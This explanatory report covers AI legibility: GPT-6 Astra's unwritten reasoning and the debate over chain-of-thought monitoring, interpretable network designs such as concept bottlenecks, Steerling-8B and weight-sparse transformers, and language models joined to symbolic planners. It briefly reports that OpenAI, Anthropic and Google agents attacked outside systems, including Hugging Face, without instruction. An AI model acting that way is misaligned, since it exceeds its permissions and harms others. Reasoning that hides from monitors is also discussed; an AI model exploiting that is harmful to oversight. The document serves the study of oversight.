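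In September, the institute had estimated 30 minutes and warned that the figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. However, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also reports a large jump in a separate test of 37 benchmarks across many subjects. Most of the benchmarks require a single-token answer. The table gives some of the scores achieved without written reasoning.

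| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 64% | 89% |
| Following a chain of linked facts | 63% | 100% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The researchers summarised such results as a time horizon, which is the time a human needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing successfully. Their best guess for Astra was 15 to 40 minutes, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

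The estimate for Astra is rough, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and the set had too few long tasks to show where Astra would start to fail. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This cut the calculated horizon from 150 minutes to about 19, with a plausible range of eight minutes to an hour. The assumption is reasonable, but the estimate depends heavily on it.

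Their fitted curve is approximately:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/18.7)^0.55)

Here t is the time in minutes that a person would need. The curve falls slowly, giving Astra a 34% chance on a one-hour task but an 80% chance only on tasks of a minute and a half or less. A horizon of 19 minutes therefore doesn't guarantee that Astra can do any particular ten-minute task without writing. Its chance is just under 60%, which is high enough to concern an auditor. If a claim takes a clerk ten minutes to assess, Astra could often reach the right decision and leave no reasoning to read.

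The same researchers found that adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The numbers held no information about the problem, but they gave the network more positions at which to compute. A long text therefore does not prove that the reasoning is in the words.

### Why architecture is only part of the cause

Avoiding recurrent depth would not be enough to keep reasoning in text, because better initial training, or pretraining, also improves unwritten reasoning. In its November 2026 study, OpenAI judged the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

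perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random from eight tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. draganover compiled further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated.

A likely reason is that prediction can require reasoning. For example, a textbook may state the answer to a sum without the working. A model that can do the sum internally will predict the next token better, so pretraining rewards that skill whether or not the developer wants it.

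This supports part of Pachocki's defence. He expected monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three: models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them smarter without written reasoning. But architecture can still make monitoring harder, and OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to work out how much of Astra's jump came from each cause.

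The two causes also imply very different capability losses. A developer that gives up recurrent depth loses one way to save money, but giving up better pretraining would mean building a worse model, which no developer is likely to do alone.

### Whether a developer can afford to refuse

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news about Astra, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Pachocki and other researchers from several leading developers, had only recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and the red line was never a binding rule.

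Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, pressed the objection after Pachocki's reply, saying it applied even if OpenAI itself went no further.

The hypothetical 60-layer network shows how such a race could work. If looping cuts a rival's computing from 30,000 layers to 25,000, a company that refuses to loop needs 20% more computing for the same answer. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The network could also loop more than three times. With 30 repeats, it would have an effective depth of 640 layers, more than ten times the original.

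Pachocki was worried about a race too. He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting one, in which rivals would give up monitorability because they believed OpenAI already had. He also pointed out that when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly so that nobody would have a reason to train the text to look good. That protected the text as evidence for OpenAI's monitors, but customers could not read it.

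Pachocki expects progress in AI to be increasingly limited by how confident developers are in their monitoring. If he is right, a developer that saves money by using latent reasoning may lose more later, when it cannot show that its next model is safe to train. On this view, legible reasoning is partly an investment in future capability. But the argument depends on developers stopping when they lose confidence, and a company that carried on regardless would avoid that later loss.

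Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued instead that written reasoning was always too fragile to rely on. The measurements partly support him, since unwritten reasoning improves with pretraining regardless of architecture. Developers who agree with him would do better to spend their money on other kinds of oversight, such as tools that read a network's internal numbers. But those tools are not ready to replace chain-of-thought monitoring, which Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, said "has no good substitute now" when Astra was released, according to The Stack.

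Written reasoning has also proved useful after an accident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. Written reasoning can justify a moderate loss of capability for as long as it lasts, even if it is too fragile to be the main safeguard.

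OpenAI has not published how much computing recurrent depth saves in Astra, or how a version without it would perform, so nobody outside the company can say whether the loss from giving it up would be moderate. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor for a modest "monitorability tax", but it did not compare looped models with ordinary ones.

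### Scrutability as a legal duty

Under a binding rule, all developers would share the loss of capability that comes with readable reasoning. Pachocki wants widely mandated safety standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

The European Union has a weaker rule. The 2025 position paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. According to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns that request into a filing to the AI Office. Reporting is a much smaller burden than giving up an efficient architecture. It would let the regulator see a decline in monitorability, but would not by itself require developers to reverse it.

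In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that developers should not make AI more capable by making it less scrutable, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They begin with the incidents of summer 2026, including the days-long attack on Hugging Face and cases in which agents from Anthropic and Google also broke into outside systems.

Accountability often depends on reasons as well as actions. Suppose an insurer's agent wrongly rejects a hundred claims. It may have misread the dates, or it may have learned that rejecting claims improves the figures its owner cares about. A court or regulator would probably treat the insurer very differently in the two cases. A chain of thought is imperfect evidence of the agent's reason, since models often leave out what influenced them. If the agent did all its reasoning internally, investigators would have to infer the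 reason from the pattern of rejected claims.

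## Networks built to be readable inside, 2020 to 2026

Investigators would depend less on what an agent writes if they could read the network that makes its decisions. Researchers have tried to make networks readable by changing how they build and train them. Some make a network base each prediction on a list of named concepts, while others remove most of its connections so that the rest are easier to follow. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a system that would state hypotheses and give each one a probability.

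### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. A neural network scores the input on a list of concepts that people have chosen, and a second component makes the prediction from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one to score ten features of a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and to grade the severity of arthritis from those scores. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that score and the model will recalculate the grade. This repeats the lapse date experiment, except that the record is now a layer of the network.

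The network needs little change. The researchers resized one layer so that it had one number for each concept, and trained those numbers to match human labels. Most of the work is in producing the labels. Ten concepts for about 36,000 X-rays require some 360,000 labels, which the researchers took from an existing medical study.

They also tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

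| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, both steps trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, concepts trained first | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, steps trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck cost nothing on the X-rays and may have helped slightly, probably because radiologists use the same features when they assign the grade. On the birds it added between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points to the error rate. The smallest loss came from training both steps together, which minimises a combined error:

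total error = error in the species + λ × error in the concepts

For the birds, λ was only 0.01, so training rewarded naming the right species much more than keeping the concepts accurate. The model could therefore put other useful information into the concept scores.

### Information that leaks through the concepts

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose the claims agent scores "policy in force" at 0.981 for customers in one postcode and 0.984 for customers in another. Both scores look like a confident yes, but the second step can learn to tell them apart and treat the customers differently. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines one form of it as a concept's internal representation holding more information about the answer than the true concept label does.

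Leakage probably explains much of concept models' accuracy at identifying bird species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers using only the attributes that people had recorded for each photograph. The best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is more than 70%. A single online worker described each photograph, so the attributes contain mistakes and 37.5% is not a strict limit on accuracy without leakage, but the gap is still too large to take the higher figures at face value.

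The standard labels for this dataset make the problem worse because they give every photograph of a species the same attributes, including ones the photograph doesn't show. A model can match these labels best by recognising the species and predicting that species' listed attributes. When Saralajew and colleagues limited a network to small patches of the image, the accuracy they could recover from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Some of the remaining scores were still misleading, because the network often used the bird's head to score its body, wings and tail.

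The loss of a few percentage points in 2020 therefore probably understates the loss from a strict bottleneck. A model that used only the stated meanings of its concepts might lose tens of points on this task, though better labels would reduce the loss. Leakage can also spoil corrections. If the model has learned to use its "curved beak" score as general evidence of the species, the second step will use a person's corrected score the same way, even though the person judged only the beak.

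Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage because a list of concepts is rarely complete. A model with no concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it can get that information some other way. He proposes training models to predict well when people have corrected all the concepts, so that the extra information doesn't undermine the corrections. This is a reasonable way to get an accurate model that people can steer, but it is less useful to an auditor, who still cannot see what the extra information was.

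Other designs put the extra information in a separate side channel, so at least its location is known. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measured how often a model's prediction stayed the same when they disabled the channel. They found that models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on the channel, and that a penalty during training reduced this dependence.

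A model may rely on its side channel even when the concepts contain enough information for the decision. Suppose the right decision is to investigate a claim if exactly one of two warning signs is present. A weighted sum of the signs cannot express that rule, so a model whose second step is a weighted sum will use the side channel instead. Making the second step easier to read can therefore shift more of the decision into the side channel, which nobody can read.

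*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes testing a model for leakage by retraining it after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about any particular image. A model that relies only on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on a test with ten kinds of object. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier design leaked strongly.

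### From bird pictures to language models

Language models have removed much of the human labour. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, had GPT-3 write the concepts and another model match them to images. Across 11 datasets, their models were about as accurate as comparable opaque classifiers, and more accurate when trained on only one example per category.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues applied the method to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). Their classifiers came within one percentage point of ordinary ones on four datasets and slightly beat them on two. People could also edit the concepts. When the researchers deleted "overpriced" from a model that classified reviews, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. According to a separate model, 79% of those reviews complained about the price.

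The small accuracy gap deserves some suspicion, however, because it depends on an adjustment to the training labels. The adjustment set a concept to zero whenever it belonged to a different category from the text. Without it, the gap was between 1 and 5 points. If "generous portion sizes" is on the list for positive reviews, no negative review can count as mentioning generous portions. The concept labels therefore contain part of the answer, and the concepts may partly encode whether a review is positive or negative rather than what it mentions.

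Writing text was harder than classifying it, because no short list of concepts covers everything a text might need to include. Sun and colleagues added a layer of unlabelled numbers beside the concepts and trained it to exclude information the concepts already covered. The text was less fluent than an ordinary model's on three of the four datasets, as measured by perplexity, but Sun and colleagues considered the differences too small to matter.

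### Steerling-8B

The largest concept bottleneck model so far is a language model with eight billion parameters from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable AI. The company's February 2026 announcement, *Steerling-8B*, presented it as the first model that can trace any token it writes to its input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The link to training data is the weakest of the three, since the model only retrieves training passages that resemble its output, and those passages may not have caused that output.

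Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June, explains the design. The company used an automated system to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses a token, it splits its internal state into three parts, and each candidate token's score is their sum:

score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

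The model learns the unlabelled concepts by itself, and there are three times as many of them as labelled ones. Because the score is a sum, an auditor can calculate exactly how much each concept added, and removing a concept subtracts that amount from the score.

In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model warns about risk and recommends diversifying. The concepts that contributed most to one passage included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". An auditor learns which topics shaped the answer, but not how the model got from those topics to its advice. Most of the labelled concepts are topics like these.

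Labelled and unlabelled concepts together account for about 88% of the model's scores, so the share that an auditor can read by name is smaller. Guide Labs could have raised the 88% to 100% by removing the remainder, but kept it because removing it reduced the model's capability too much.

A commenter in a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* worried that the labelled concepts might make the model look interpretable without affecting its decisions. The design largely prevents this, since every concept's contribution is part of the score. The more serious risk is leakage, as in Guide Labs' example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The calculated effect would be correct, but the concept's name would mislead the auditor.

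The loss of capability seems modest. Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept layer, and reports that the layer reduced performance by a small, fixed amount that did not grow with computing. But Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computing as the largest of these, and the company compared it only with other developers' models. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B at 48.2% but behind Llama 3 8B at 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B at 67.3%. The two higher-scoring models used at least twice as much computing as Steerling, and Guide Labs also attributed some of Steerling's weaknesses to its training schedule and a shortage of mathematics and code. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how much the concepts themselves reduce capability.

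### Networks with most connections removed

A concept layer leaves the rest of the network opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole computation easier to follow. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the numbers that connect one part of a network to another) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each part could then affect only a few others, so the model had less room to spread one idea across many parts.

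They looked for circuits, the small sets of parts that perform a particular task. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. One signals that a quotation mark is there. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, a component that looks back over earlier tokens uses the first number to find the opening mark, and copies the second number forward.
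3. The copied number determines which closing mark the model writes.

The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. The researchers checked such circuits by fixing every other part of the network at its average value, which left performance on the task intact. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance.

Another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake, which is what an auditor would want from a readable design. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averaged a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. A long list would therefore dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

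On average over 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Each circuit still took a researcher roughly a day to understand, and the tasks were very simple. The main parts of the quotation circuit had 41 connections to the whole network. The main parts of the bracket circuit had 283, and its minor parts added another 1,217.

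Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. Computer chips are much better at multiplying full grids of numbers than at skipping scattered zeros. Better software and training methods could reduce the waste, but they doubt that sparse models will ever be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones. Leike had contemplated a tax of only about 100 times the base cost, even for alignment research.

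Enlarging a sparse model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made it more capable and easier to interpret. But it was hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studied one of these models and other small ones, and found that people could explain many of the non-zero weights individually, far more than in ordinary networks. This strengthens the case that sparse models are readable, but does not show that they stay readable at larger sizes.

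### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing what each theory predicts:

probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (probability of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

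One proposed use of Scientist AI is to check another agent's actions. Suppose an agent is about to delete some files. Scientist AI gives a 90% probability to the theory that the files are temporary, in which case deleting them has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. It gives 10% to the theory that another program needs them, in which case the chance of harm is 30%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%. If the limit is 1%, Scientist AI blocks the deletion. An engineer can see that nearly all the risk comes from the second theory. If she can rule it out, the risk falls to 0.1% and the agent may proceed.

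Real problems have far too many possible theories to list, so a neural network would have to learn which ones to propose and how probable each is. An auditor could then read the proposed theories but not necessarily how the network chose them, and the network might never propose the theory that mattered.

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build a Scientist AI. In 2024 he and several colleagues had already derived limits on the probability that an action causes harm when nobody knows which theory is true, and tested them on a toy problem. LawZero does not seem to have published a test of a complete Scientist AI against an ordinary agent, so the loss in capability remains unknown.

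The main objection is that a system that only answers questions may be unable to do an agent's work. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) argues that agents have an economic advantage because customers want things done, and that they can also become more intelligent by choosing what to investigate and compute. Using Scientist AI to check an ordinary agent avoids part of this objection, since the agent still does the work. But the operator then has to run two systems, and the agent's own reasons are still hidden. If checking an action takes as much computing as choosing it, the check doubles the computing required.

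### Distance from the frontier

| Design | Largest test | What an auditor can read | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 8 billion parameters | Concepts behind each token | Small in small models; unmeasured at full size |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | Circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computing |
| Scientist AI | No complete system | Hypotheses and their probabilities | Unknown |

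These models are far smaller than the leading ones. Most leading developers no longer publish model sizes, but Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and took about 500 times as much computing to train as Steerling-8B. The weight-sparse models were hundreds of times smaller still, counting only their non-zero weights.

None of the designs yet shows an auditor an agent's goal and its plan for reaching it, as STRIPS did in 1971. If an agent built on Steerling-8B rejected an insurance claim, the auditor might see that concepts about insurance and dates contributed to the wording, but not whether the agent was trying to apply the policy correctly or to reduce payouts. Guide Labs hopes that future versions will let people monitor and correct an agent's concepts while it works.

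### Readable design or later interpretation

The alternative is to train an ordinary network and interpret it afterwards. This doesn't reduce capability, because the model stays the same, and it works on models that people already use. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) give examples of practical success in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Anthropic examined a Claude model's internal activity during a safety audit, and other researchers extracted new chess concepts from a network and taught them to human players. Learned chess evaluation may therefore become easier to understand without becoming weaker.

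But Orgad and colleagues also find that much of this research uses small models and simplified tasks. Changing a model's instructions or training it further often controls its behaviour better than methods based on its internals. Most of these internal methods also need access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models often lack.

Guide Labs' main argument for readable design is that ordinary training does not push a network to organise itself in ways people can understand. A popular way to interpret a network after training is to use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal numbers into features for people to label. Guide Labs cites research in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features in the same model, and random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some tests. The features an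 auditor relies on may therefore come from the method rather than the model.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, write that a company can manipulate some explanations produced after the fact to hide its use of sensitive information. They want developers to build in logs that link each decision to the parts of the network that produced it, so that auditors, insurers and buyers can check them. They accept that this would reduce raw capability.

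Gao and colleagues tried to combine the approaches by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with bridges that translate between their internal numbers. When they changed the quotation mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change over to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type of quotation mark. A similar test on another task worked less well. They suggest building sparse models only for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, which would cost far less than making an entire frontier model sparse.

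For a narrow decision with a good list of concepts, such as grading an X-ray, the evidence favours readable design, much as Rudin argued for tables of data. For general agents, weight sparsity is too inefficient to replace standard networks, and interpreting a model after training is more practical. A concept layer might be feasible, since it takes up only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and would be a smaller share of a larger model. A developer could measure the layer's effect on capability by training two large models that differ only in that layer.

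## Language models joined to symbolic planners, 2023 to 2026

A concept layer can show which topics shaped a network's answer, but not what an agent is trying to do or how it plans to do it. A symbolic planner works from an explicit goal and produces an explicit plan. Its main drawback since STRIPS has been that someone must first describe the world and every possible action in a formal language, a form of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Language models can write formal languages, so researchers have tried using them to write these descriptions.

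Most of the experiments use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation that describes actions much as STRIPS did. A PDDL task has two files. The domain file lists the types of action, with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A warehouse might use the same domain file for years but would need a new problem file for every job.

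### Translating a request for a planner

In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the language model only translates. If a user asks a robot to put the red block on the blue one, GPT-4 turns the request into a problem file, a classical planner chooses the actions, and GPT-4 puts the resulting plan into English.

The language model needed an example to translate well. Without one, it wrote a file that used a made-up fact called "empty" and left out that the bottom block was on the table. After seeing one translated problem of the same type, it wrote a file the planner could solve.

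Liu and colleagues tested the method on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. If any correct plan counts as a solution, GPT-4 solved about 17% of the tasks by itself and about 69% with the planner. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in the problem files. In a domain where robots paint floor tiles, for example, the files left out the connections between tiles, and the planner solved none of the tasks.

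This was a large gain for a legible design, but a human expert still had to write each domain file.

### Proposing plans for a checker to reject

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a design, LLM-Modulo, that gives the language model a larger role. The model proposes a plan, and external critics test it.

Suppose a user wants a three-day trip for under $900. The model proposes an itinerary. One critic adds up the prices and gets $960, while another finds that a museum is closed on the chosen day. The model receives both errors and tries again until every critic accepts the plan or the system stops. An accepted plan is certain to satisfy the rules that reliable critics check. But the model may never propose a good plan, even if one exists.

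*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) tested the design on travel planning. Ten rounds of criticism raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 21 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Kambhampati and colleagues saw the language model as a replacement for the "knowledge engineer" of the expert systems era. They acknowledged that writing a critic can take substantial work, although a model can help. The critics leave a useful record of why each rejected plan failed, but it doesn't explain why the model proposed the plan that passed.

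### Writing code for the planner

A language model can also improve the planner itself. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write heuristics that estimate the distance to the goal. For each domain, a model wrote 25 versions in Python. The researchers tested them on training tasks and used the best one for all later tasks in that domain.

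The heuristic that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for stacking blocks is easy to follow. Each misplaced block adds 1 to the estimate, plus 2 for every block on top of it, so a misplaced block under three others adds 7. An engineer who thinks 7 is too high can lower the 1 or the 2.

| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard FF heuristic | Simple Python planner | 243 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | Simple Python planner | 373 |
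| Best traditional heuristic tested | Fast C++ planner | 324 |
| Best statistically learned heuristic | Fast C++ planner | 371 |

All the experiments cost about $7 in model fees. A bad heuristic can slow the search, as happened with the floor tiles, but it cannot produce an invalid plan, because the planner still checks every precondition. This is one of the clearest cases of a readable design gaining capability with almost no spending or human labour, although each domain still needed a PDDL description.

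Corrêa and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model wrote the world model as code, with one function to list the possible next states and another to test whether the goal had been reached. People had to correct errors in the functions, and the search could solve only small tasks because it had no heuristic.

In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write Python programs to solve any problem in a given domain. The programs provably respect the domain's rules, and they solved more competition problems than classical planners with the same time and memory. Surprisingly, the models sometimes did better when predicates and objects had meaningless names, such as "p2 o1 o3" instead of "at dog kitchen".

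### Frontier models planning by themselves

These designs made most sense when language models were poor planners. The usual evidence came from PlanBench, a test whose block-stacking problems have at most five blocks and need no more than 16 steps. In results Kambhampati and colleagues published in 2024, Claude 3 Opus scored highest on these problems, at 59%. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and facts, no model solved more than about 4%. Such a change doesn't affect a classical planner, so they concluded that the models were probably recalling similar plans rather than working them out.

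That conclusion is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with classical planners on 360 new tasks in eight domains, including block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks. The models received the PDDL files but no tools, and a validator checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The results below include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers added in 2026.

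| Planner or model | Solved with normal names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini beat both when the names were normal and nearly matched Scorpion Maidu when they were disguised. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, so it may have benefited from similar problems in its training. But across the four domains it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks when the names were disguised. Later models are probably stronger.

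Results differed widely between domains, which the overall totals don't show. Gemini solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the 45 planetary rover tasks, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. A classical planner therefore still adds accuracy in some domains. It also has a decisive advantage when the user needs the shortest possible plan, which this test did not require.

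Some models still plan less well when familiar names are disguised. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the facts in small block-stacking problems a few at a time. The model's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% when every name was new. The model always answered, so its failures looked like plans until a checker tested them. A company whose files use internal codes instead of ordinary words might have the same trouble.

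The classical planner also needs far less computing power. It runs on one ordinary processor core and often finishes within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, the opaque method in this comparison, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Where a frontier model already solves the tasks, the planner mainly adds a guarantee that the plan is valid. A validator can provide the same guarantee by checking the model's plan, which is far easier than finding one. Software can also use the domain file to work out the reasons for the steps, whether a planner or a language model wrote the plan. In a plan to drive a truck to London and unload a parcel there, for example, it can work out that the first step makes the second possible. Most of the legibility comes from having the task in a formal language, so the important question is who writes the files that describe the task.

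### When the model writes both files

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write the domain file as well, from a plain description that named the available actions but not their preconditions or effects. The model could check its syntax, run a planner, and ask a second model to review the resulting plan against the description, but no person corrected its work. The researchers then ran each plan in a simulation of the real task, which the model had never had access to.

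With DeepSeek v4 Flash, this method solved 89.6% of 106 problems. When the same model wrote plans directly, it solved 74.5% overall but none of the problems with more than 100 objects. The formal files still improved accuracy for this model, and they gave people a task description they could inspect and reuse.

PDDLCoder used far more tokens than direct planning. It wrote about 33,000 per problem, compared with 7,400, and read about 173,000, compared with 2,500. Much of what it read was its own files and tool results. An organisation that reused the domain file would not have to generate it again, but Laule and colleagues generated both files afresh for every problem.

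### Knowledge for older agent architectures

Soar and the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents both needed hand-written knowledge. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes an office robot built on Soar that learned new tasks partly from people's instructions in ordinary language.

The same group then used a language model to supply much of that instruction. In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues noted that a model's answer may not suit the robot's situation. For example, the answer might be to put a mug in a dishwasher that the kitchen doesn't have. Their agent therefore collects many answers and evaluates them before adopting one.

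After a single attempt at learning a task, the agent completed 77% to 94% of it without human help and 100% with human oversight. The oversight took less work than before because people mostly said yes or no to answers the agent had already checked, whereas previously they had to explain the goals themselves.

In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) used a language model to turn a plain description of a class of problems into a specification that a reasoning system could use. *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (2024) describes a project that aimed to remove human supervision entirely by having the model reflect on its own answers.

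*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had models write Soar's rules directly. The system ran each set of rules in Soar, and a second model used the results to suggest improvements. All the tests used the water-jug problem, in which the aim is to measure out a given amount of water with two jugs. The system produced working rules more than 86% of the time, and the best rules solved the puzzle in about twice the minimum number of decisions. But it could look up Soar's official examples, which include solutions to this puzzle. The result shows that a model can write valid Soar rules, but is little evidence of whether it could have written the rules for TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots.

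Language models fit naturally into BDI agents, whose plan libraries cover only the situations developers foresaw. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that the model propose beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules decide which ones the agent adopts and when it reconsiders them. If an unfamiliar alarm sounds in a fuel system, the model could draft a plan, and the agent would commit to it only after a feasibility check or a person's approval.

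*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) cites ChatBDI, which adds language models to Jason, an established platform for BDI agents. The paper warns that the computation and delay the models add could be a problem for agents that must react in real time. Few published success rates seem to exist for BDI agents with language models, so it is unclear how much human correction they need. Such an agent's records would show which plan it adopted and which rule allowed it, but not why the language model drafted the plan that way.

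### A valid plan for the wrong problem

A planner guarantees only that its plan solves the problem in the files. If the translation into those files is wrong, a valid plan can still do harm.

Suppose a maintenance robot has to replace a filter in a pipe that carries hot oil. The manual says to close the valve, drain the pipe, open the filter housing and change the filter. A language model turns the manual into these actions:

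| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Close the valve | None | Valve closed |
| Drain the pipe | Valve closed | Pipe empty |
| Open the housing | Valve closed | Housing open |
| Replace the filter | Housing open | New filter fitted |

The model has left out one precondition, that the pipe must be empty before the robot opens the housing. The planner's shortest plan for fitting a new filter has three steps: close the valve, open the housing, and replace the filter. Hot oil sprays out when the robot opens the housing. A validator approves the plan because it checks the steps against the same faulty file.

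The search makes the omission worse. Draining the pipe, as modelled in the file, adds a step and does nothing the goal requires, so a planner that minimises steps will always skip it. A language model planning directly from the manual might well have kept the step just because the manual includes it.

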